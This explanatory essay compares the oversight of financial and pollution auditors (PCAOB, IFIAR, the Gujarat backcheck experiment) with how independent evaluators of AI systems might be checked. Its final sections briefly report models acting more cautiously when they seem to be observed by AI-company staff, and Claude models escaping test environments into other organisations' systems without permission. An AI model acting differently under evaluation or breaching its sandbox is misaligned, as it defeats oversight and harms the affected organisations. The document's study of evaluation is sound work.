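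The central rule of the actuaries' agreement, which assigns a case to the country where people use the work, would be hard to apply to AI evaluators. It is simple when a pension report goes to a single regulator, but a report on a model that hospitals in forty countries use would count as practice in all forty, and forty bodies could claim the investigation. When it is unclear who should investigate, the agreement has officials from the bodies confer, which is workable among three countries. Evaluators would need a fixed rule, for instance that the evaluator's home body investigates and that bodies elsewhere can submit evidence and appeal if it drops the case. That would avoid duplicate cases, but the evaluator would be investigated by a body they pay to belong to.

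## Why did governments take over much of the policing of auditors?

American audit firms used to inspect one another. From 1977 their national body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), had firms with listed clients review each other's work every three years. The largest firms, which competed with each other, usually reviewed one another. No large firm ever failed a review. Audits that had led to lawsuits went to a separate committee, so reviewers rarely read the files most likely to contain a serious mistake.

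A Public Oversight Board, made up mostly of prominent outsiders, supervised the scheme, but the auditors funded the board. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted the board to check whether firms obeyed the rules on independence, and the AICPA section that financed the board refused to pay for the work.

Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. When the SEC began asking questions in the autumn of 2001, Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents. In January 2002, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest peer review, by Deloitte.

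A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then little of the firm remained.

Enron alone might not have ended self-regulation. A bill to create a new audit regulator faced strong opposition until late June 2002, when WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen had also audited, admitted to hiding $3.8 billion of expenses. Three weeks later the Senate passed its version 97 to 0, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July. The Act barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies.

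The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five members, approves its budget and rules, and can overturn its penalties. Exactly two of the five must be, or have been, certified accountants. Most of its funding comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so auditors can't cut off the money as they did in 2000. The AICPA still runs peer reviews for firms that audit only private companies.

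### What the PCAOB can do to a firm

A Denver firm that wants to audit a listed brewery must first register with the PCAOB and disclose its clients, fees and any disciplinary cases. Auditing a listed company without registering is illegal, so registration works as a licence.

The firm then has to accept inspections, every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies and at least every three years otherwise. The inspectors are the PCAOB's own employees. They choose which audits to examine, partly based on risk, then read the files and question the staff.

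The PCAOB publishes a report on each inspection. The public part describes audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence, though it doesn't name the companies. Criticisms of the firm's quality control go into a second part, which is secret at first. If inspectors found, for instance, that the Denver partners had too many clients to supervise any audit properly, the firm would have twelve months to fix the problem. The PCAOB would publish the criticism only if the firm didn't fix the problem to its satisfaction in that time.

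This gives firms a strong reason to fix their faults, but the brewery's directors may hire the firm during those twelve months without knowing about the problem. Still, they learn more than they would from the yearly summaries that IFAC asks for.

For the worst cases, the PCAOB can fine firms and individuals, suspend or bar people from auditing listed companies, and cancel a firm's registration. The 2002 Act capped fines at $2 million for a firm and $100,000 for a person per violation, or $15 million and $750,000 for intentional or reckless conduct, and the caps have since risen with inflation. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. Hearings are private unless both sides agree to open them, so a case can run for years without clients knowing.

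### Regulators elsewhere, and a forum for them

Other countries set up similar regulators within a few years. Canada created one in 2003, and Britain and Japan moved the inspection of major audits to independent bodies in 2004. In 2006 the European Union required every member state to have public oversight of auditors, partly because Parmalat, an Italian dairy group that had reported a bank account that didn't exist, collapsed in 2003. Under the American law, foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States also have to register with the PCAOB, which relies more on a home regulator's inspections the more independent that regulator is. A government that wanted fewer American inspectors in its audit firms therefore had another reason to build an independent regulator of its own.

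These regulators formed the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) in 2006. It resembles a professional federation, except that its members must be independent of the profession. IFIAR describes itself as a platform for dialogue and sharing information, and it has no power to inspect a firm or discipline a regulator. Its best-known product is an annual survey of its members' inspections. According to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, inspectors found at least one fault in 35% of the audits covered by the 2025 survey.

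### Audit files in China

Audit regulators need to read files in other countries, a problem that the professional federations mostly avoid. Many governments disliked the idea of American officials going through documents on their territory. Most eventually agreed to joint inspections with their own regulators, though Belgium signed an agreement only in 2021.

China held out longest on principle against foreign inspections. Its government treated audit files as potential state secrets and stopped firms from handing them to foreign authorities. Chinese firms could still register with the PCAOB and sign the accounts of about 200 companies listed in New York, although no PCAOB inspector had full access to the firms' files.

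In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented sales worth about $300 million. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the limit to two years.

Faced with the loss of access to American investors, the Chinese authorities signed an agreement in August 2022 that let the PCAOB choose for itself which firms and audits to inspect, read complete files and interview staff. About thirty inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They found that in seven the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. In December 2022 the PCAOB declared that it had full access, a judgment it has to revisit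 every year.

Only a government with a very large stock market could have made the threat that led to the agreement. The Chinese accountancy institute belongs to IFAC, but neither IFAC nor Jamaica's regulator could have got anyone access to those files. The agreement also lasts only as long as the Chinese government cooperates.

### Who controls the international boards, and who pays for them?

Once states were inspecting auditors, they also had reason to ask who wrote the auditors' rules. The auditing board (IAASB) and the ethics board (IESBA) were committees of IFAC, so the profession was writing the standards that regulators would enforce. IFAC agreed to reforms in 2003, and the Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB) was set up in 2005 to check that the two boards followed proper procedure. The Madrid-based PIOB says it is legally a committee of a Spanish foundation. IFAC still housed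 and paid for the IAASB and IESBA.

The Monitoring Group sits above the PIOB. Monitoring Group (2026) lists seven members: the international bodies for securities, banking and insurance regulators, IFIAR for audit regulators, the Financial Stability Board, the European Commission and the World Bank. The other six members are all official observers at IFIAR.

The group began a review of the system in 2015 and published its plan in July 2020. The plan's stated aims were greater responsiveness to the public interest and better audits (Monitoring Group, 2020). INTHEBLACK, an Australian accountancy magazine, explained that the plan kept three tiers but replaced both boards with new ones on which investors, regulators and others would sit beside accountants.

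On 1 January 2023 the IAASB and IESBA stopped being committees of IFAC and became part of a new body, the International Foundation for Ethics and Audit (IFEA), incorporated in Delaware. IFAC still promotes adoption of their standards through its national bodies. The table shows who now appoints whom, and where the money came from in 2024.

| Body | Role | Who chooses its members | Who paid in 2024 |
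|---|---|---|---|
| PIOB | Approves the boards' standards and picks their members | Monitoring Group, except the chair, whom the securities regulators' organisation appoints | IFAC 26%, the six largest audit networks about 20%, the European Commission about 14%, others the rest |
| IFEA trustees | Run the foundation that employs the boards' staff | PIOB nominates four and IFAC two | IFAC 98%, the Australian Treasury 2% |
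| IAASB and IESBA | Write the standards | PIOB | IFEA |

IFAC has thus lost its say over who sits on the boards, apart from its two nominations to the trustees, but it still provides almost all the funding. IFEA's *2024 and 2023 Financial Statements* (2025) record $18.97 million from IFAC in 2024, some of which came from large audit firms. This equals $15.5 million plus the $3.47 million that IFAC charged the foundation for office services. An Australian grant funded work on sustainability standards.

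IFAC can't tell the boards what to write, but its own board and its council of national bodies approve the budget that each year's payment depends on. At the end of 2024 the foundation had reserves of $5.2 million, less than four months' spending. If the ethics board wanted to ban audit firms from consulting altogether, it would know that the ban's strongest opponents could cut off its funding within a year. There is no sign that IFAC has tried this, and the foundation's members say they want more money from outside the profession.

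The PIOB has struggled to find that money. IFAC deliberately cut its contribution, in line with the 2020 plan, from €1.4 million in 2022 to €950,000 in 2023 and €650,000 in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Activities of the IFRS Foundation, EFRAG and PIOB in 2024* (2025). New donors didn't fill the gap, so the PIOB became more dependent on the audit firms, with the six largest networks making a one-off payment of €500,000. Together, IFAC and the networks covered about 46% of the 2024 budget, up from the 41% that IFAC alone had covered a year earlier.

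IFAC's last payment, of €500,000, was due in 2025. The Commission warned that the PIOB would face another shortfall unless it found other sponsors, and called the need for a solution urgent. Regulators want independent standards but have contributed little money towards them. In 2020, the PIOB welcomed contributions of 6.15 million yen (roughly €50,000) from IFIAR and €10,000 from the Swiss audit regulator. A standards body for AI evaluation would probably find regulators similarly reluctant to fund it and AI developers willing to do so.

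The foundation's trustees said in 2025 that they were considering how to simplify the system, including the division of work between IFEA and the PIOB, and that any changes would follow in 2026. In March 2026 the PIOB was still referring to collective efforts to strengthen the system (PIOB 2026). The Monitoring Group extended the terms of the PIOB's chair and three of its members to the end of 2027, which looks more like a way to delay a decision than a settlement.

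### A cure, or a new dependence?

The case for state oversight rests mainly on the weakness of the peer review that preceded it. Peer reviewers came from competing firms and passed every large firm, including Andersen after Enron had collapsed. PCAOB inspectors don't work for a rival, their findings are partly public, and a firm that ignores them can lose its right to audit listed companies. These differences may or may not make audits more accurate, but a committee of competitors would be very unlikely to fine a firm $25 million, as the PCAOB did with KPMG's Dutch firm.

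Critics reply that the PCAOB merely depends on different people. The SEC, whose majority changes with the presidency, replaced the entire board in 2017 and 2018, removed the chairman in 2021 and asked his successor to resign in 2025. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The proposal failed on procedural grounds, because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in a budget bill.

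The PCAOB survived, but with less money. Its 2026 budget fell by 9% to $362.1 million, and board members' pay fell by about half (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%*). For 2027 it has approved $350 million, about an eighth less than in 2025, subject to the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). When Kyle Hauptman took his seat in August 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in new board member*), only one of the five members had been on the board at the start of 2025.

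The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, says he wants to get "back to the basics" of rigorous audits. Under the strategy for 2026 to 2030, enforcement will concentrate on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That could be a sensible use of a smaller budget, but it could also mean leaving alone a firm whose careless audits haven't yet cost anyone money. Andersen's work for Enron would have seemed to fit that description until 2001.

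Other changes point more clearly towards lighter supervision. The PCAOB has proposed dropping a 2024 rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August 2026 it was also preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

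The SEC also plans to ease some of the post-Enron audit rules. Accounting firms could lose more than $400 million in fees as a result and are trying to keep them, according to *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026), which drew on the Financial Times. The firms that once resisted regulation now have a financial interest in keeping part of it.

American politics also reaches the international boards. The securities regulators' organisation nominates the Monitoring Group's chair, but *Audit Standard Setting Boards’ Strategic Positioning for 2028–2031* (2026), a submission by the investment manager Sarasin & Partners, points out that the current chair is an SEC official. The SEC can therefore influence both the American regulator and the group that oversees the international standard-setters, though it is one of seven organisations in that group.

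Both kinds of overseer have been vulnerable to whoever controlled their money. The auditors refused to finance an awkward inquiry in 2000, and politicians cut the PCAOB's budget in 2025. But the PCAOB is harder to abolish because its powers are set by statute. A hostile SEC can shrink its inspections, but only Congress can end them, whereas the old Public Oversight Board dissolved itself in 2002.

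## Does outside inspection make auditors more accurate?

Most of the PCAOB's staff work on inspections, so cutting its budget does the most harm if inspections improve audits. Inspection results alone can't show whether they do, because the inspectors choose the files and decide what counts as a fault. Researchers have found better evidence by comparing auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it couldn't. The clearest test involved auditors of pollution from Indian factories.

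### What the inspectors find

IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) covers 836 audits of listed companies by the six largest audit networks. Regulators found at least one serious fault in 292 of these audits, or 35%. The share fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022 but has risen every year since. The networks have agreed with IFIAR to aim for 24% by 2027.

American results, by contrast, improved. According to Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, PCAOB inspectors concluded that the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) had signed their opinions without enough evidence in 8% of the audits inspected in 2025, down from 20% a year earlier. The rates for the other two large firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, also fell, but only to 34% and 33%.

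| | Six networks worldwide (IFIAR) | Big Four in the United States (PCAOB) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30% | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% | 26% |
| 2023 | 32% | 26% |
| 2024 | 34% | 20% |
| 2025 | 35% | 8% |

IFIAR's years and the PCAOB's don't match exactly, because IFIAR goes by the date of its survey and the PCAOB by the date of the inspection. The PCAOB published its 2025 results in August 2026, so IFIAR's 35% doesn't include them.

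Inspectors can fault an audit even when the auditor reached the right conclusion. If she accepts a company's valuation of a warehouse without testing the assumptions behind it, they will count a fault even if the valuation is correct. Estimates of this kind are the most common problem in IFIAR's survey. IFIAR doesn't count how many faulty audits involved accounts that were wrong, partly because many regulators have no mandate to decide that. The survey also includes failings that have little to do with the numbers, such as how auditors communicate with the client's audit committee. Inspectors criticised this in 79 audits in 2025, up from 24 the year before, which may explain part of the rise in the overall rate.

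The PCAOB picks most of the files it inspects because they look risky, so the rate of faults it finds probably overstates how common they are across all audits. A change in how inspectors choose files could change the rate even if auditors worked the same way. Some other regulators choose files for reasons other than risk, and most don't inspect every network's firm each year, so a lower rate in one country may not mean its auditors are better.

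George Kramer, who spent twelve years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that the Big Four improved as fast as their inspection results suggest. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000. Firms see a draft of each report and have 30 days to challenge it in private, so he suspects, though he admits this is speculative, that the PCAOB's new board or the SEC removed faults that the staff had found. He adds that the PCAOB published a staff study of the previous year's smaller improvement but nothing similar this time.

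There are reasons to doubt that the inspectors became more lenient. The Big Four's deficiency rate was already as low as 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, so 8% is less of an outlier than it looks beside the three previous years. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they selected in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026)), so they were not lenient with everyone. EY credits its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But the largest firms are probably also the best able to put pressure on a regulator, and the law keeps their challenges secret. An outsider can't tell from the published rates whether the auditors improved or the inspectors became more lenient.

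### Auditors beyond the inspectors' reach

China and some other countries kept PCAOB inspectors out for years, so researchers could compare auditors of American-listed companies who could be inspected with those who could not.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Those it could inspect more often warned that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began, so an earlier difference between them is unlikely to explain the results. The improvement appeared even in countries with their own audit regulator.

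Yet a warning isn't necessarily a sign of careful work. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia checked several common measures against the PCAOB's inspection findings. Several held up, but audits that ended in a warning about the client's survival were more likely to contain faults. Auditors may issue the warning to protect themselves. Warnings are one of Lamoreaux's three measures, so the result for that measure may show that inspections make auditors more nervous, whether or not they check more.

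Krishnan, Krishnan and Song (2017), in *PCAOB International Inspections and Audit Quality*, studied what changed after a foreign audit firm's first inspection. Their main measure uses accruals, the income and costs that a company records before any cash changes hands. Managers can improve a year's results by recording income early, so researchers estimate the normal accruals for a similar company and treat the rest as a possible sign of manipulation. These abnormal accruals shrank for the firm's American-listed clients after the inspection. The clients' share prices also followed their accounts more closely once the inspection report was out.

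The comparison group included clients of uninspected auditors in the same countries, which helps rule out national changes as an explanation. Many countries were reforming their accounting at the time. The European Union, for example, switched to international accounting standards in 2005, the year the PCAOB's foreign inspections began.

Auditors whose inspection reports listed faults improved no more than those with clean reports. This is hard to explain if inspections work by showing firms their mistakes, because the firms with mistakes should then have gained the most. Perhaps an inspection makes every firm more careful, or perhaps accruals are too crude a measure to pick up the difference. It is also unclear whether inspecting jointly with the local regulator works better than inspecting alone, since joint inspections improved accruals more and solo inspections improved the link with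 share prices more.

Inspections may also improve work that the inspectors have no right to see. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. Their audit quality improved after the auditor's first inspection, by more than the threat of inspection alone would explain, which suggests that firms changed their general habits. *Audit Regulation and Debt Financing*, which examined how companies borrow, instead found that the threat had more effect than the inspection. The studies examined different outcomes, so both could be right, but they leave open how many visits a regulator needs to make.

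Investors seem to value the inspections. Shroff (2019), in *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, found that after an auditor received a clean report, its clients raised extra outside funding equal to 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. The sample covered 35 countries from 2002 to 2014, according to MIT Sloan, and the effects were larger where no local regulator inspected auditors. But Shroff measured the confidence of lenders and shareholders, and a clean report could reassure them even if the auditor was mediocre.

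Nearly all the studies suggest that audits improve after inspections, but they rely on indirect signs of accuracy. Nobody knows a company's true profit, so researchers can't check directly whether an auditor's answer is right. Measurements taken at a chimney are easier to check because someone else can repeat them.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced environmental audits for factories that could pollute heavily. Each factory hired a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

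By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try another system at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a randomly chosen 233 of them came under new rules:

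- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept her.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat measurements backchecks.
- In the second year the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

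The other 240 factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some of these factories without warning the auditors.

Auditors' reports under the old system were largely made up. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on dust and soot from boiler chimneys, whereas the backchecks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. Auditors also failed to identify some very clean factories, probably because making up an ordinary reading cost less than taking a real one.

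Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, while the backchecks found that 56% were. The new rules cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the dust readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked for factories in both groups. The researchers compared each firm with itself and found it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors volunteering for the experiment. A stricter comparison, which set each firm's readings against the backchecks, found a difference in the same direction but relied on far fewer readings and was less certain.

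About six months after the last audits, pollution at the factories under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from one factory to another. The reduction was in waste water, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

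The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts and remained above the limits. They also faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in over 70% of cases when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the scheme cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

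### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately. Some evidence on the individual parts comes from when and where auditors changed their reports.

| Change | How it could help | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A factory can't shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one | None |
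| Flat fee from a pool | The fee covers the measurements and doesn't depend on the result | None, and extra income alone can't explain why the same firm reported differently for its two sets of clients |
| Backchecks | A false reading may come to light | Tentative: auditors who had recently had a backcheck reported more accurately for factories under the old rules |
| Pay for accuracy | Honest readings earn more | Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when this pay began |

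The strongest of these clues is the sharp rise in reported pollution just as the accuracy payments began. Reported pollution had been falling through the first year as factories cleaned up. But this was a comparison over time, so something else that changed that season could have contributed.

Higher fees, backchecks and random assignment probably depend on one another to work. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the factory. Backchecks are less effective if the factory still chooses the auditor, because a reputation for leniency keeps bringing in work. Random assignment is little use if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. The PCAOB's inspections resemble only the backchecks, since the audited company still hires and pays the auditor.

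The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors.

### What a credential adds by itself

The auditors who invented readings in Gujarat had the right degrees and a certificate from the regulator, and they knew that a false report could cost them the certificate. The credential wasn't enough to make them honest. The experiment had no uncertified auditors, so it can't show whether certified auditors were any better.

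The American inspection results raise a similar doubt. The Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton all rely on licensed accountants and follow the same auditing standards, but inspectors found faults about four times as often at the two smaller firms. A licence may set a minimum, but it doesn't explain differences of this size. Some people also cheat to get the licence, as in the EY case.

None of this is direct evidence of what membership of a professional body, an ethics code or a certificate does by itself. Measuring that would require comparing practitioners with and without the credential who worked for the same kinds of client under the same incentives. Otherwise, certified practitioners might look better only because careful people are more willing to sit exams.

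Certification still played a part in the reform. The researchers could assign any auditor to any factory because every auditor on their list had already met the same technical requirements. Auditors could also lose their certification, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that better pay and a real chance of getting caught may have made that threat more effective.

### Could someone backcheck an AI evaluator?

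The general lesson from Gujarat is that the same firm can report truthfully or falsely, depending on who hires it and whether anyone checks its work. This is not specific to pollution audits, so an AI evaluator whom the developer hires and pays probably faces the same temptation to report falsely. The remedy is harder to apply to AI because it relied on a second person being able to repeat the measurement cheaply.

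Some AI tests are well suited to outside inspection. Suppose the model that summarises patient records is allowed to omit at most ten allergies per thousand records. Its true rate is twenty, but the evaluator reports nine to keep her client. If a second evaluator tests the same version on a thousand fresh records and marks the summaries by the same rules, he will find more than ten omissions about 99 times in 100. He may need only a few hours of computing and some marking, which would perhaps cost less than a trip to a factory.

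In borderline cases, a single backcheck could not show whether the first evaluator had misreported. If the true rate were twelve, an honestly run second test would find ten omissions or fewer about a third of the time. The Gujarat scheme avoided this problem by averaging each auditor's errors over several pollutants and many factories. An evaluator with only three clients would take years to build a comparable record.

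Open-ended testing is the hardest to repeat. If specialists spend a month trying to make a model do something dangerous, a second team would need about another month and would probably find different flaws. The second team could confirm the reported flaws fairly quickly, but an evaluator who wants to please the developer will omit flaws rather than invent them, and an omission may be an honest miss. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution in which whoever commissions the inspection secretly changes what is being inspected and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a regulator could have a known defect put into a copy of the model and give that copy to the evaluator. The developer would have to cooperate and keep the secret from an evaluator it may be paying.

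Reading the evaluator's files, as the PCAOB does with auditors, may be more practical for this kind of work. Automated logs can record every question put to the model and every answer, often more completely than an auditor's notes record a conversation with a finance director. A reviewer could then see whether the team found a serious flaw and left it out of the report, but the logs wouldn't show what the team never thought to test.

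Access would be a bigger obstacle for AI evaluators than it was in Gujarat, where the regulator had legal authority over the factories and the colleges could arrive unannounced. An AI developer can refuse a second evaluator, or replace the model before the second evaluation starts. A law or contract would have to require the developer to keep a frozen copy of the tested version and let other evaluators use it.

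Random assignment would also need adjusting. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping auditors with a client for longer than a year where learning the client's business takes time, as it does in financial audits and probably would with a large AI developer. There are also far fewer developers of the most advanced models than there were factories in Gujarat, which had hundreds, so an auditor who annoyed one could easily be assigned another the next year. An evaluator of the most advanced models might be assigned to the same few developers repeatedly, and could still gain from a reputation for leniency if she also sells them advice.

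Accurate reports changed factories' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them. If no authority can stop a developer from selling a model that leaves out allergies, an honest evaluation will have an effect only if customers such as the Portuguese hospital act on it. A hospital that has already built the model into its records system may keep using it.

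## Who evaluates AI systems today, and what do new laws ask of them?

From 2028, Illinois can fine a large AI developer that does not get an outside audit. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and California and Virginia have passed laws about the auditors. The people who might do these audits already test AI systems, but they differ widely in who pays them and how much access they get.

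### Who does the testing now

Government institutes test models at public expense, so they don't depend on developers' fees. The US Commerce Department runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain has the AI Security Institute. Both need developers' cooperation to get access to a model before release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

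CAISI has published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, CAISI also worked with the British institute on a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. All three compete with American products, so a buyer in Brazil might reasonably ask whether an American agency would be as quick to publish unfavorable results about an American model.

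Some of the US government's criteria for evaluating AI models are secret. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House went through an evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but didn't publish it. Developers take part voluntarily, and the executive order behind the framework rules out treating it as a licensing requirement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

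Non-profit testers live mainly on donations and grants. METR, a Californian group that measures how well models complete long tasks unaided, takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Transluce, a research lab led by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, reported a finding in August 2026 that affects every evaluator. Its researchers gave models the same tasks but changed who the model seemed to be talking to. With employees of AI companies, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason at greater length, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

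The effects were small on average. Still, an honest evaluator could report that a model behaves well when that is true only of how it behaves for evaluators. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder to spot. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants to sample models when they have no sign that anyone is checking. Steinhardt objects that this finds problems only after they have happened.

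Audit and certification firms charge the companies they assess, and some combine older kinds of assurance with tests of AI. For example, the AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and a company called AIUC now offer a joint service. It pairs SOC 2, an accountant's examination of how a company protects its customers' data, with a certificate for AI agents that involves new tests every quarter. Audit and certification firms face more outside checks than other evaluators, since accreditors inspect accredited certifiers and the AICPA runs peer reviews of accounting firms. But an inspector who knows how to review a SOC 2 file may not be able to judge a test of a language model.

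Developers' own teams are the least independent evaluators, but they see the most and find problems that are hard to see from outside. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

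| Evaluator | Who pays | Access to the model | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Whatever the developer agrees to, plus public versions | Its own government |
| Non-profit tester | Mostly donors and grant-makers | Whatever the developer allows, plus public versions | No regular inspector, though other researchers can repeat published tests |
| Audit or certification firm | The company it assesses | Whatever the contract provides | Accreditors or peer reviewers, for some kinds of work |
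| Developer's own team | The developer | Nearly everything | Managers and the board, and soon an outside auditor at six companies |

Evaluators tend to lose some independence as they gain access. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, partly to confirm whether a promised slowdown in development was real. At Anthropic they would see about as much as the company's own risk teams and could publish what they found. Chiodo agrees that auditors mainly need to talk to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he expects auditors who have a desk at the company and go to Friday staff drinks to find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

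Amodei's plan lets Anthropic redact security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary passages, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Edwards expects commercial and political motives to determine which passages qualify. The accountants' ethics code limits familiarity with a client by requiring key partners to rotate off after seven years. Embedded AI evaluators would probably have to rotate much sooner, since they would work at the company every day.

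### What the research papers leave out

Academic work gives lawmakers little help in defining who counts as an AI auditor. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a review of whole-system audits, researchers searched six databases in November 2024 and added papers from their own collection. They screened 4,259 documents, including many duplicates, and kept 58.

Of the 58 documents, 38 proposed a new way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. Only 26 called anyone involved an "auditor", and most of these gave no details of the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. The other 32 did not specify the role. Developers of the system took part in 27 of the audits, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification.

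Even the outside auditors in the collection depended on the company they audited. The auditors of the hiring platform Pymetrics, for instance, worked with the company to get information and examined only one of its products because they could not get access to the others.

The searches are two years old, but they show how unsettled the job was shortly before the states began to legislate on it.

### Illinois requires an audit every year

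Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state to impose safety duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an independent annual audit. The earlier laws mostly make developers assess their own risks and publish the results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and that five senators and no House members voted against it.

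The audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

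Each developer must write and publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor then checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, which include following its own framework. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, such as protecting unreleased models from theft, but leaves most of the content to the developer, so a company that sets modest goals will find the audit easier to pass.

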